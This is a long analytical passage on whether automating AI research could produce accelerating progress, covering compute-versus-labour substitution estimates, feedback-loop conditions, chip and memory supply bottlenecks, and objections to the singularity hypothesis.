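A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and said it was still unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs get larger. If they do, the estimate near zero is closer to the truth, and a shortage of chips will soon limit what extra cheap labour can achieve. If they can keep learning from trials of a fixed size, labour can make up for much more of the shortage.

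### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson thinks researchers can extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. He argues that large trials cannot be essential, because algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can run far fewer experiments at the scale of the largest training runs than it could ten years ago. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But each leading laboratory may still run as many of these experiments as it used to, because its own spending has grown so fast, and the worldwide total would then be a poor guide to how many the researchers at the frontier could run.

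Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined which methods had produced the past gains. An earlier study had estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score.

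Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and everything tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold rather than 7.9-fold. A laboratory with thousands of agents each finding a small improvement should expect similar overlap.

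Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training compute of 2023, the switch to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All the methods whose benefit does not depend on scale together gave a 2.6-fold gain.

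Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two methods that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is still 6.5 times larger. The result also depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to far larger ones. The two methods kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key slope by 25 per cent in either direction.

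If this account is right, much of the progress that looks like the product of research came from applying a few ideas with ever more compute. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that grow larger each year but all use the same improvement, worth a constant twofold gain. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all compared with plain Transformers, because nobody has found anything new. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would lose the part of this progress that comes from scale, and extra researchers would have to make up for it with new ideas.

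Researchers with little compute might fail to recognise the best ideas. A method that will be worth hundreds of times its cost in a large model may bring only a modest benefit in a small one, or even make it worse. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reports from a literature review and some small tests that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply have found them in small models and scaled them up.

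The evidence is less one-sided than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues found, using tiny models, that the advantage of Transformers grows with size. They trained models of several sizes and measured how quickly performance improved with size, rather than comparing two designs at one size. Unlike researchers in 2016, they knew which two designs to compare, but abundant labour is well suited to running such comparisons on thousands of candidates.

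The history of Chinchilla scaling also supports both sides. An influential 2020 study recommended putting too much of a training budget into larger models and too little into more text. Later work attributed the error partly to the small size of the models tested, and more compute would have allowed larger ones. But the study had also left some parameters out of its count and used an unsuitable setting at the start of each training run, and a more careful researcher might have noticed both without more compute. Extra labour can probably replace some large experiments, but not reliably enough for a laboratory to commit to a billion-dollar training run without doing any.

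### Choosing experiments better

Researchers can also get more out of a chip by choosing better experiments to run on it. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their comparison of models and experts to measure this. Only the time spent on experiments counted against the chip budget, so the model or expert could spend any amount of time thinking within a 120-hour limit.

Opus 5.5 matched the experts' best scores 2.3 times as fast, so its choices helped as much as 2.3 times the compute would have. Jaffe and Sherburn call this figure its compute multiplier. In the formula, the multiplier applies to E, so it raises the ceiling on progress as well as the current pace. In the example with ρ at −0.2, adding researchers of the same ability could never take progress past 32 times today's speed, but if better choices made every experiment 2.3 times as useful, the ceiling would rise to about 74 times today's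 speed.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. Models are getting much quicker at matching what an expert can do with 40 chip-hours, but their ability to go beyond it is improving more slowly. A laboratory at the frontier needs results that nobody has reached before, so the slower trend may better predict what it will gain.

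In this set-up, each researcher had one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. It does not show that a laboratory could do the same research with half as many chips. The problems also gave quick feedback, whereas the hardest ideas to test are those whose value appears only after a long and expensive run.

### A tenfold cut in compute

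Greenblatt used guesses and the answers to some poll questions to estimate how much research would slow down if laboratories had a tenth of their compute. He thought researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly after adapting to the shortage.

He put this into the Cobb-Douglas function. If research effort is proportional to E^p × L^(1 − p), cutting E tenfold while L stays the same divides research effort by 10^p. Setting 10^p equal to 2.5 gives:

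p = log10(2.5) ≈ 0.4

The exponent is therefore 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour. Ten times as much labour with the same chips would raise research effort by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.

That last figure doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas function, as long as returns to scale are constant. A laboratory with ten times today's labour and ten times today's compute would do ten times as much research. If it lost nine-tenths of its compute, by Greenblatt's estimate it would slow down 2.5-fold. It would then have ten times today's labour and the same compute as today, and would do research at four times today's pace.

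For larger increases the choice of function matters again, because one judgement about a tenfold cut cannot determine ρ. The table shows three versions of the formula with the weights adjusted so that each gives the same 2.5-fold slowdown:

| Substitution parameter | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 4 | 16 | no ceiling |
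| ρ = −0.2 | 4 | 12 | about 210 |
| ρ = −0.4 | 4 | 10 | about 22 |

Greenblatt's figure thus suggests that labour can make up for scarce compute better than Epoch AI's analogy with manufacturing implies, even if one accepts the manufacturing value of ρ. Because of the weights, losing 90 per cent of the chips brings a fairly mild 2.5-fold penalty.

Other sources suggest that compute matters more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI, assumes rather than estimates an exponent of 0.5, so that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If the exponent equals compute's share of the research budget, it was about 0.6 to 0.67 for OpenAI in 2024. At 0.67, losing nine-tenths of the compute would slow research nearly fivefold, and ten times the labour would speed it up only about twofold.

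Greenblatt also measures labour by how fast the staff work rather than how many there are. To allow for duplicated work, he raises the number of staff to the power of 0.7, so ten times as many researchers count as five times the labour. Research then goes about 2.6 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if the same staff worked ten times faster. A laboratory with enough inference compute would therefore gain more from running its agents ten times faster than from running ten times as many, if it could choose.

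### Experiments that could settle more

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of existing data would add little, and that the field needed experiments. They suggested randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovered. In data from companies, the results could reflect better researchers receiving more compute, which random assignment would rule out. They also proposed testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms.

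Testing whether a method works at the frontier requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill did not expect experiments to resolve the question completely.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour as well as compute. This would be expensive with people, so they suggest using AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

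Answers to those questions would help establish how much weight compute has today, but not where the ceiling is. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort 1.41-fold if ρ is zero and 1.40-fold if it is −0.2, and no manager can judge progress that finely. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate the two cases much better, because research effort would rise tenfold if ρ is zero and sixfold if it is −0.2. No laboratory could have run that trial with people, but one with tens of thousands of agents could give a few teams 100 times as many agents as the others, keep their chips for experiments equal, and compare their findings.

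## Whether AI research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

A laboratory can give its teams 100 times as many agents only if it has the chips to run them. By 2010, several researchers had predicted that computing power equal to a human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within two decades after that. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software came late.

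### How many researchers the chips can run

The number of automated researchers, N, is the available inference compute, K, divided by the compute that each one needs, c:

N = K / c

Suppose a human-level AI needs 10^18 operations a second, and the largest project can afford 2 × 10^18. If the software is ready at that point, the project can run two copies. If the software takes another 20 years, and the computing power the project can afford doubles every two years, its computing power will grow 1,024-fold and it will then be able to run 2,048 copies.

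*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's 2010 summary of the argument, concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by growth that keeps pace with hardware, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a sudden jump.

The chips of 2026 look more like the late-software case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one workday. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

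This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. If OpenAI kept 99 per cent of its capacity for customers, it could run 200,000 AI researchers. If each day of expert work also took 100 times as much compute, the number would fall to 2,000, comparable to the human research staff of a leading laboratory.

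### Researchers or experiments

An automated researcher draws no wage, but its chips could have run experiments instead. Suppose research effort is proportional to the number of researchers to the power 0.6 and the number of experiments to the power 0.4, the exponents that follow from Ryan Greenblatt's guess about a tenfold cut in compute. The best split of the chips then matches the exponents:

| Chips running researchers | Chips running experiments | Research effort, compared with the best split |
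|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 73% |
| 99% | 1% | 31% |

A laboratory loses little if its split of chips between researchers and experiments is slightly off the best one, but it loses a great deal if it neglects either use. With 100,000 chips and researchers that need two chips each, it would run 30,000 researchers on 60,000 chips and leave 40,000 chips for experiments. If a better algorithm halved the chips each researcher needed, the laboratory could run 60,000 researchers on the same 60,000 chips, and research effort would rise 1.5-fold. Under this formula, the best split of chips would stay the same. If researchers and experiments were stronger complements, the laboratory should move some of the freed chips to experiments, because the extra researchers would otherwise have too few chips to test their ideas.

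### The feedback loop

Better algorithms add to research labour in two ways. If a model needs less compute to run, more copies of it can run on the same chips, and more efficient training produces a more capable model from those chips. The larger or more capable workforce then finds further improvements. But it will tend to find the easy ones first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

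Automating AI research is not enough to bring about an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" do so. Suppose machines do all the research, and every improvement lets a laboratory run 10 per cent more automated researchers. If the next improvement requires 5 per cent more work than the last, it will take less time, but if it requires 15 per cent more, it will take longer and progress will slow down.

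Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also applies while people still do part of the work. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while human staff and chips stay fixed.

1. The new methods make further improvements easier or harder to find. By itself, this changes the improvements made in a year by u per cent.
2. Models become y per cent more capable.
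3. Each per cent of added capability raises research effort by x per cent, so research effort rises by xy per cent.
4. Each per cent of added research effort brings v per cent more improvements a year, so the better models bring vxy per cent more.

Yearly improvements therefore rise by u + vxy per cent. If that is more than the 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the percentage growth rate goes up, and progress accelerates. The condition is u + vxy > 1. Subtracting u from both sides and dividing by 1 − u gives a product of three terms:

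[v / (1 − u)] × x × y > 1

The division assumes that u is below one, meaning that past discoveries could not sustain an acceleration without better AI. The term in brackets is the return to research, which measures how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster. The other terms are x, the response of research effort to capability, and y, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

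### Fifteen per cent a point

To estimate these terms, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the return to research equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln(3) / ln(3), or 1. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has gone with a rise of about 6.5 points in the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and define capability so that y is 6.5. The condition then becomes:

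1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

A one-point gain in score must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

A year's progress shows why the threshold makes sense. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, models gain about seven points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort roughly triples too. Better models would then supply the growth in effort that laboratories have so far obtained by hiring people and buying chips.

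For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. At that rate, a year's algorithmic progress would raise research effort about 1.9-fold rather than threefold, so progress would slow down without new staff or chips.

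### How much weight the calibration can bear

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
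| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, AI research has already passed the threshold, even at 9 per cent a point. The growth in research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the recent surge in compute for coding agents because they expect it is still a small share of spending. Including it would raise their estimate of that growth, which would lower the return and raise the threshold, unless algorithmic progress had sped up too.

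The figure of 6.5 for y also assumes that better algorithms can stand in for more chips, but many past improvements worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A leaves it at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. In this case, y would be zero on a fixed stock of chips, and the loop would stop. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found methods that work best in large runs because their compute was growing. With fixed compute, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do.

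The figure of 9 per cent a point is the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely too high. That gain also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8. And the gain is in the productivity of people, who supply only part of research effort. With an exponent of 0.6 on labour, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort 2.3-fold, or about 5 per cent a point.

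However, the gain per point could have risen recently without showing in an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have raised it by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

They also suggest a way to estimate x without asking staff. Suppose one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute, as data from 2023 imply. Then x is inference compute's share of research spending multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the upper end, x would reach 0.15 only if agents accounted for just over half of research spending. But this method treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one, so it would miss the benefit of a model that could do research that no number of weaker copies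 could.

Cheaper inference creates a separate feedback loop, because it lets a laboratory run more agents without training a better model. This could push progress past the threshold even if the main loop fell short. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak for now, because the agents' results in METR's NanoGPT trial improved little once spending passed a few thousand dollars.

Even an acceleration that meets the condition may be short. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts, each of which uses 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one part by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the run becomes only about twice as efficient. The acceleration ends unless AI can also improve the other part.

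### When AI does all the research

With full automation, a simpler version of the condition is enough. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers, so research labour is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then:

constant × A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more progress extra researchers bring when they work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that their ratio, r = λ/β, is above one. This ratio is again the return to research, with labour as the only input that grows. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because it adds researchers without making them cleverer.

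Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compared past growth in efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. They judged that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort grows, which would put r above one. Other kinds of software have improved at very different rates. Training efficiency for image-recognition systems took 16 months to double, and nearly half of the algorithm families in one broad survey had barely improved over several decades.

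Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, used later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. These put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but the 90 per cent interval extends below one in two of them. Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent (2^−0.39) as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

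A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, although one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. Growing compute may explain the high λ, since laboratories gained chips and researchers over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that this could also make r look too high, but they give reasons why r could be too low as well, such as the omission of many improvements made after a model's initial training.

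### What fixed experiments do to the loop

Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out the limit on experiment compute. Accounting for it with an exponent of 0.6 on labour lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.84, which is less than β. Progress then slows down, with each doubling taking about an eighth longer than the one before.

But better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments, the limit disappears and each doubling again takes 24 per cent less time. With these exponents, progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency allows at least 23 per cent more useful experiments.

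Better algorithms can easily speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips unless useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates don't settle whether they do.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to allow for this uncertainty in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their simulation, AI replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, while compute stays fixed. They drew the main quantities at random from these ranges:

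| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r, adjusted for limited experiment compute | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Total efficiency gain before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | – |

In about 60 per cent of the simulations, AI made more than three years' progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten years' progress. Within four months, it made more than three years' progress in about 40 per cent of the simulations and more than ten years' progress in about 10 per cent.

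The immediate speed-up accounts for much of this. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, it makes eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of AI progress, even with no further acceleration. At the median r, the acceleration would be brief. Suppose software can improve 10^10-fold, or double about 33 times, before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling, so r would drop from 1.2 to below one after six doublings, and progress would then slow.

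Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up is largely a matter of judgement. One of their sources is a survey of five researchers, whose guesses about the effect on total AI progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so scarce compute never strictly limits research effort, and it includes no pauses for people to check whether the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

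### The time it takes to train a model

A laboratory with enough researchers and experiments still has to wait for its models to train. Ord calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a laboratory can complete only a limited number of rounds by any given date, so capability cannot grow without limit by that date, no matter how much each round adds.

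Growth without limit requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord describes an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. They take two years to double the chips' speed, then one year to double it again, then six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely.

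In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of efficiency would take about 16 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. The laboratory would therefore have to make several doublings of progress with each run, or improve its existing model without training a new one. Faster algorithms could also shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which laboratories use some of their gains to do this, and their main conclusion did not change.

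Progress can accelerate even if each generation of models takes some minimum time to produce. If one model were twice as good as its predecessor, the next four times as good and the one after that eight times, progress would speed up even if each took three months to train.

### David Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find too quickly for such growth to last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy catches come first, and AIs doing research would be fishing in the same pond as people. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s this had fallen to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years,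 increased 18-fold.

The models of feedback already include this effect, as β or as a low value of u. The evidence on chips also shows that ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out acceleration. Over those 43 years, research effort had to increase 18-fold to keep up the rate of progress, but capacity grew about three million-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in capacity by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives an r of about 5. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their numbers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. This r would be lower for labour alone, since the research effort also included equipment.

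Thorstad's better reply to such calculations is that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Exponential growth in compute has brought at best linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. The ECI follows the same pattern, rising about 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Whether that is enough depends on how much each point adds to research effort. If each point adds 9 per cent, a tenfold rise in efficiency increases research effort about 3.7-fold, compared with tenfold at the threshold.

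Thorstad's case is strongest against forecasts that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The acceleration would need to last for a much shorter time for a laboratory to make three years' progress in one, and Thorstad allows that research can go some way beyond current knowledge before diminishing returns become severe.

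He also points out that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Progress that needed more hardware would have to wait for mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that these could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

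## How fast money can be turned into more chips

A laboratory that earns more from better models can spend the money on chips, which help it find the next improvement. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms because chips have to be manufactured. The laboratory signs a contract with a cloud company, which orders servers, and a chip designer such as Nvidia orders the parts. The makers of those parts may then have to build new plants.

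Suppose a new model has doubled a laboratory's revenue by June. If chip makers have spare capacity, they can process the silicon by about October and finish the chips by December, and a data centre can have them running by the following March. If the chip makers must first build a new factory, the chips may take another three years, by which time the laboratory will have replaced its models several times.

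### How fast supply is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, which is the source of the 3.3-fold yearly growth used earlier. That average went back to 2022, so it included the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published a lower figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

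If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, three-fifths of installed AI computing power is less than a year old. Laboratories therefore depend heavily on the latest deliveries, and a shortfall in chip production would slow the growth of their computing power almost at once.

Most of the money comes from a few large technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment as well as chips:

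| Planned capital spending for 2026, billions of dollars | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That was also 84 per cent of what they spent in the whole of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, their spending will have grown about 1.7-fold a year from 2024 to 2026.

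Better chips account for most of the difference between 1.7-fold growth in spending and 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Nvidia's 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years is roughly 1.5-fold a year, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.5 gives just over 2.5. The match is partly luck, since other companies buy chips too and some of the spending goes on buildings, but it suggests that rising budgets have provided somewhat more than half of the growth.

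Laboratories can also get more work from each chip. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chip sales therefore understate the growth in the supply of automated researchers, though they may be a better guide to how many experiments those researchers can run.

### Lead times from design to data centre

Designing a new AI chip typically takes two to three years, but companies work on several generations at once, so they can release a new chip every year or two. A better design gets more computing power out of the same factories. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Each chip was also about a fifth more powerful on average, so the total computing power it shipped doubled.

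Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Delivery usually takes more than a year, and the factory then needs months to install and adjust the machine. ASML cannot quickly raise its output on its own, because it depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

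A new factory for advanced chips commonly takes two to four years from the start of construction to full production. Even a working factory needs about three months to turn a blank disc of silicon into finished circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others, has most of the world's capacity to produce the most advanced processors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

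Manufacturers then mount the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI found that this packaging step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. A packaging line can often open within a year or so, since it needs less precise equipment than a processor factory.

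Memory makers can respond by converting lines that produce ordinary memory, which is fairly quick but leaves less for phones and computers, or by building new factories, which takes years.

Epoch AI assumes that finished chips take about three months to reach a data centre and start running. On that assumption, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running. The four million not yet running were probably at least as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together. The delay can be longer if a site has no power.

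### Memory is probably the scarcest part

SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, has said that memory will be in short supply through 2030. The company has an interest in saying so, since customers who expect a shortage will accept higher prices and longer contracts. SK Hynix also affects how long the shortage lasts, because it decides how many factories to build.

Independent figures for 2025 support the claim that memory is scarce, but they cannot confirm a forecast for 2030. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculation. Without a new factory, AI companies that outbid every other buyer could have got about eight times as many processor dies, but at most 11 per cent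 more high-bandwidth memory or packaging.

Memory's share of spending on AI chip components also rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 per cent, Epoch AI reports. Memory's share would rise even without a shortage if chips used more memory, so this is weaker evidence than the 90 per cent figure. Together with the faster expansion of packaging lines, this evidence makes memory the most likely bottleneck in late 2026.

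Relieving the memory shortage would not help for long. If AI companies' use of processor dies grew 2.5-fold a year and total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12 per cent to 100 per cent in a little over two years. Better designs would delay this, but chip makers that want to sustain the present growth through the end of the decade need to build processor factories now, even though memory is the more urgent shortage.

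### Could buyers pay for faster factories?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman describes a rush to manufacture chips once a cent's worth of electricity can do research that would now cost hundreds of dollars. He argues that if research done by machines is worth far more than chips cost, buyers can pay so much for chips that a new factory recovers its cost in a year.

He puts TSMC's yearly revenue at about $70 billion and its plant at about $100 billion. Suppose a second TSMC would spend $30 billion a year on wages, materials and power, and investors would fund it only if it earned back the $100 billion in its first year. It would then need $130 billion of revenue that year, so it would have to charge about 86 per cent more than the first TSMC for the same output.

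AI companies could easily afford this. Processor dies make up only 13 to 14 per cent of spending on AI chip components, so the increase would raise component costs by about 12 per cent. If packaging prices rose as much, the total increase would be about 25 per cent. The price of a finished chip would rise by a smaller percentage, because Nvidia charges well above what the parts cost. A chip that did a skilled professional's work would still be worth far more than its price, as in Shulman's comparison with wages.

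A one-year payback would also make manufacturers less cautious. They normally worry that demand will fall before a plant has paid for itself. With prices this high, one year of strong demand would cover the plant's cost, and customers could remove most of the remaining risk by paying in advance.

But the year begins only when the factory opens. Suppose manufacturers put all their profits into new plant and borrow nothing. Each dollar of plant earns p dollars of profit a year, and new plant takes T years to build. The plant that opens today was paid for with the profits of T years ago, when there was less plant to earn them. The growth rate g, measured continuously, must therefore satisfy:

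g = p × e^(−gT)

| Profit per dollar of plant | No construction time | One year to build | Three years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a year (pays back in one year) | 2.7-fold yearly growth | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| $4 a year (pays back in three months) | 55-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

If factories take three years to build, quadrupling the profit raises growth from 1.4-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Building them in one year would raise growth almost as much without any increase in profit. Manufacturers could grow faster than the table shows by borrowing, but all of them would then compete for the same lithography machines and experienced engineers. A manufacturer can get its machines sooner by paying ASML more, but this cannot increase the number of machines ASML makes this year.

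Money can shorten some delays. Builders can work in shifts, and governments can issue permits faster. Shulman cites how quickly China and Dubai have built cities as evidence that construction speeds up where it is allowed and the rewards are large. Steps that must happen in sequence are harder to shorten. Engineers cannot test a factory's machines before they arrive, or learn why its chips fail before it has made some.

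The quickest effect of a high price is to move chips from one user to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A laboratory whose research had become extremely valuable could rent chips from other users within weeks. Together, the three could in principle quadruple their compute this way once, before anyone built a factory.

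After ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $102.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Manufacturers could increase production this quickly partly because AI chips used a small part of the world's capacity for making processors. Yet processors, packaging and memory have been in tight supply since 2023, despite Nvidia's high margins. Shulman is probably right that buyers can afford almost any number of factories, but they would still have to wait years for most of the chips.

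### When AI pays for its own chips

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumed a fixed stock of chips. They also give a version in which AI raises income, and the income buys more compute. Three effects are then added together, and progress accelerates if the sum is above one:

- better models find better algorithms, as before;
- higher income pays for more training compute and data, which produce better models;
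- higher income pays for more experiments and agents, which find better algorithms.

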